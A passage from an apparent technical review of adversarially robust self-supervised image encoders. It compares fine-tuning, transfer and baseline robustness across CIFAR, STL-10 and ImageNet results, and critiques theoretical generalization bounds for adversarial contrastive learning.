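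Ordinary fine-tuning is the method to avoid because it can destroy robustness. Addepalli and colleagues report that a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100 had 60.22% clean accuracy and 26.36% accuracy under GAMA, the faster stand-in for AutoAttack. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. The network can lower its clean loss by using any feature that helps on clean images, even one that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Fan and colleagues left ordinary fine-tuning out of their study because they considered it unable to preserve robustness. Clean accuracy does not reveal the loss of robustness, so a user who downloads a robust encoder and fine-tunes it in the usual way could easily miss it.

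Training only the probe on attacked images does not make an ordinary encoder robust either, because attacks still move its representations too far.

A more powerful classifier can weaken robustness even when the encoder is frozen. On CIFAR-10, replacing ProFeAT's linear probe with a two-layer network raised clean accuracy from 87.44% to 89.37% but lowered accuracy under GAMA from 52.24% to 50.00%. The same change lowered DeACL's robustness on CIFAR-100 by 2.6 points. The extra layer trains on clean images, so it can learn to use fragile combinations of features that a linear layer cannot.

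### Transfer to other datasets

Addepalli and colleagues also transferred WideResNet encoders from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 and to Caltech-101, a set of 101 object categories with at most 30 training images each. They used either a clean probe or 25 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack for the probe and under GAMA for fine-tuning. Accuracy on the same encoder differs by only about half a point between the two attacks.

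| Pre-training on CIFAR-10 | STL-10 probe, clean | STL-10 probe, attacked | STL-10 fine-tuned, clean | STL-10 fine-tuned, attacked | Caltech fine-tuned, clean | Caltech fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, supervised | 67.15 | 30.49 | 64.58 | 32.78 | 62.46 | 39.40 |
| DeACL | 66.45 | 28.43 | 61.65 | 28.34 | 62.65 | 39.18 |
| ProFeAT | 69.88 | 31.65 | 74.12 | 36.04 | 66.11 | 42.12 |

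The frozen ProFeAT encoder has 51.95% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 31.65% on STL-10, even though the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. An encoder's robust accuracy on the dataset it was trained on is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness on other datasets.

Label-free training seems to transfer better than supervised training when the encoder stays frozen. When a ResNet-18 was transferred from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.95% for ProFeAT, 30.71% for DeACL and 22.26% for TRADES. The three were within about a point of each other on CIFAR-10. The advantage can disappear with fine-tuning. When the WideResNet was transferred from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, ProFeAT led TRADES by 8.2 points with a probe but by only 0.2 points after adversarial fine-tuning.

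### What ordinary encoders already resist

We can credit adversarial training with a gain only if we know how robust the encoder would have been without it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) measures this baseline for seven public self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without attacks. The classification tests use 18 attacks that perturb each image separately and 16 that add the same pattern to every image.

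The table gives average scores under attack with the encoder frozen. Classification scores are accuracies in per cent, and the second column is an average over nine smaller datasets. The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones in PASCAL VOC photographs. The detection score measures how accurately a system finds people in the INRIA Person photographs. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

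| Encoder | ImageNet | Nine other datasets | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | 38.9 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| VICReg | 37.0 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 36.5 | 37.8 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| DINO | 34.2 | 35.6 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
| SwAV | 32.6 | 32.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 32.1 | 33.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| Supervised | 34.5 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 18.0 |

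With a linear probe, all seven self-supervised encoders are more robust than the supervised one on the nine datasets other than ImageNet. Only four are more robust on ImageNet, so Çağatan and colleagues overstate the result when they say that self-supervised models are consistently more robust there. The ranking is also evidence against Gupta and colleagues' view that negatives explain fragility, because MoCo v3 uses negatives and ranks first, while DINO and SwAV use none and rank near the bottom.

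The advantage mostly disappears in segmentation, where every encoder loses about three-quarters of its clean score. The detection scores show no clear pattern, but in a separate test on COCO, the supervised encoder was the least robust detector.

Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images also narrows the differences between encoders. Under attacks on single images, the rank correlation between an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet and on the new datasets was 0.79 with a probe and 0.12 after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack, the supervised encoder went from the most robust of the eight with a probe (42.8% accuracy) to the least robust after fine-tuning (62.3%). Ordinary fine-tuning raised every encoder's accuracy in that test, but it destroyed the robustness of the TRADES network. These results are compatible because an ordinary encoder has little robustness to lose and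 the one-step attack was very weak.

That weakness limits the whole study. The main per-pixel budgets are 0.25 and 1, evidently in units of 1/255. At the smaller budget, 20-step PGD left MoCo v3 with 42.4% accuracy on ImageNet and the supervised encoder with 35.3%. At the larger budget, every ResNet-50 fell to 1.5% or less. The averages also mix attacks that barely work, such as single-pixel changes, with attacks that reduce every encoder to zero, so a different selection of attacks could change their ranking.

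These results show that the right baseline for a defence depends on the attack budget. At 8/255, adversarial training accounts for nearly all the robustness in the CIFAR tables, and ordinary self-supervised training adds almost none. At a fraction of 1/255, a well-chosen ordinary encoder is already fairly robust. A defence tested at budgets this small, such as the contrastive losses Ko and colleagues tested at 0.002, therefore has to beat the best ordinary encoder on the same task with the same final step.

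### A bound on the downstream risk

The experiments leave open why an encoder trained against a label-free attack should protect a classifier at all. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, derive a guarantee from a simplified model of the data. Every image belongs to a hidden class. A positive pair consists of two images drawn independently from one class, and a negative is an image from a class drawn at random. The training loss for an image $x$ with positive $x^+$ and negative $x^-$ is

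$$\max_{x' \in U(x)} \ell\left(f(x') \cdot (f(x^+) - f(x^-))\right)$$

where $U(x)$ contains the allowed perturbations and $\ell$ is a convex loss, such as $\ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v})$. The attack is instance-wise, since it changes $x$ and leaves the other two images alone.

Let $L_{con}$ be the average of this loss over all data, $\tau$ the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and $L_{sup}$ the average loss under attack of the best linear classifier, over all tasks with two classes. With high probability, the encoder $\hat{f}$ that minimises the training loss satisfies

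$$L_{sup}(\hat{f}) \le \frac{1}{1 - \tau}\left(L_{con}(\hat{f}) - \tau \, \ell(0)\right) + \frac{G_M}{1 - \tau}$$

where $G_M$ covers the difference between a training set of $M$ examples and all possible data.

The first term follows in three steps:

1. Consider a classifier whose weight vector for each class is the mean clean representation of that class. The best linear classifier does at least as well.
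2. An attack on this classifier faces the average positive and the average negative. The training attack sees one particular positive and negative and can adapt to them, so it raises the loss at least as much.
3. With probability $\tau$ the negative is a false negative. The two class means are then identical, and the average loss is at least $\ell(0)$. Subtracting that share leaves the loss on pairs from different classes.

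With ten equally common classes, $\tau = 0.1$, and the logarithmic loss has $\ell(0) = 1$. A training loss of 0.4 then makes the first term $(0.4 - 0.1)/0.9$, or about 0.33. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 1, so if $G_M$ were negligible, at most a third of the attacked images would be misclassified.

The theorem assumes that positives are independent photographs of one class, but in practice they are two views of the same photograph. The guarantee averages over tasks, so results on a particular task can be worse, and it covers only classes that appear in the pre-training data. It applies to a classifier built from class means or to the best possible linear classifier. A probe trained on clean images may be less robust than either, as the gains from training RoCL's probe on attacked images suggest. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the encoder.

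### Is the bound tight enough to use?

The difficulty is $G_M$, which Zou and Liu bound, for a network with $d$ layers, by a quantity that grows with the square of the product of the layers' norms and shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{M}$. For a three-layer network with 100,000 weights in total and a norm of 3 in each layer, trained on 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, this bound exceeds 20 million under a per-pixel attack, up to a constant factor. Random guessing between two classes has a loss of 1, so the bound gives no useful numerical guarantee even for a network this small.

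Such looseness is common. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) compares a similar bound with measurements on supervised networks. On CIFAR-10, the measured gap between training and test performance was 9.21% on clean images and 51.41% under attack, while the bound on the gap under attack was about 60 billion. Zou and Liu's formula also understates the effect of the budget. In the three-layer example, raising the budget from zero to 8/255 increases $G_M$ by only 3%, whereas the measured gap for the supervised networks was more than five times as large under attack as on clean images.

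The bound could still suggest useful changes to training. Because it favours small weights, Zou and Liu added a penalty on the layers' norms and tested a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. The penalty raised robust accuracy by at most 1.6 points in three of four settings. In the fourth it added almost ten, but clean accuracy also rose by 12 points, which looks more like an unusual training run than an effect of the penalty. Better evidence comes from DeACL, whose accuracy under AutoAttack fell by more than ten points when Zhang and colleagues weakened the weight penalty. The bound also becomes tighter when each image is compared with the average of several positives and several negatives, and larger groups did improve robustness in Zou and Liu's experiments. Forming these groups exactly as the theory requires would take class labels.

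Other theoretical work starts from the representation, so it doesn't need the hidden classes. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that the robustness of the representation bounds the robustness of any linear predictor built on it. This is the same approach as Nguyen and colleagues' bound for tasks not yet known, and it is easier to use because a researcher can estimate how far an attack moves a particular encoder's representations.

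*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyzes when a classifier trained only on clean images inherits robustness from its encoder. It assumes that each input combines a few hidden features from a large set. Clean pre-training can reach its lowest loss with neurons that each mix several features, and the downstream classifier is then not robust. If adversarial pre-training leaves each neuron responding to at most one feature, the classifier inherits robustness. This may explain why a classifier trained on clean images is robust on top of a robust encoder but not an ordinary one, though the proof applies only to a simple network and very small perturbations.
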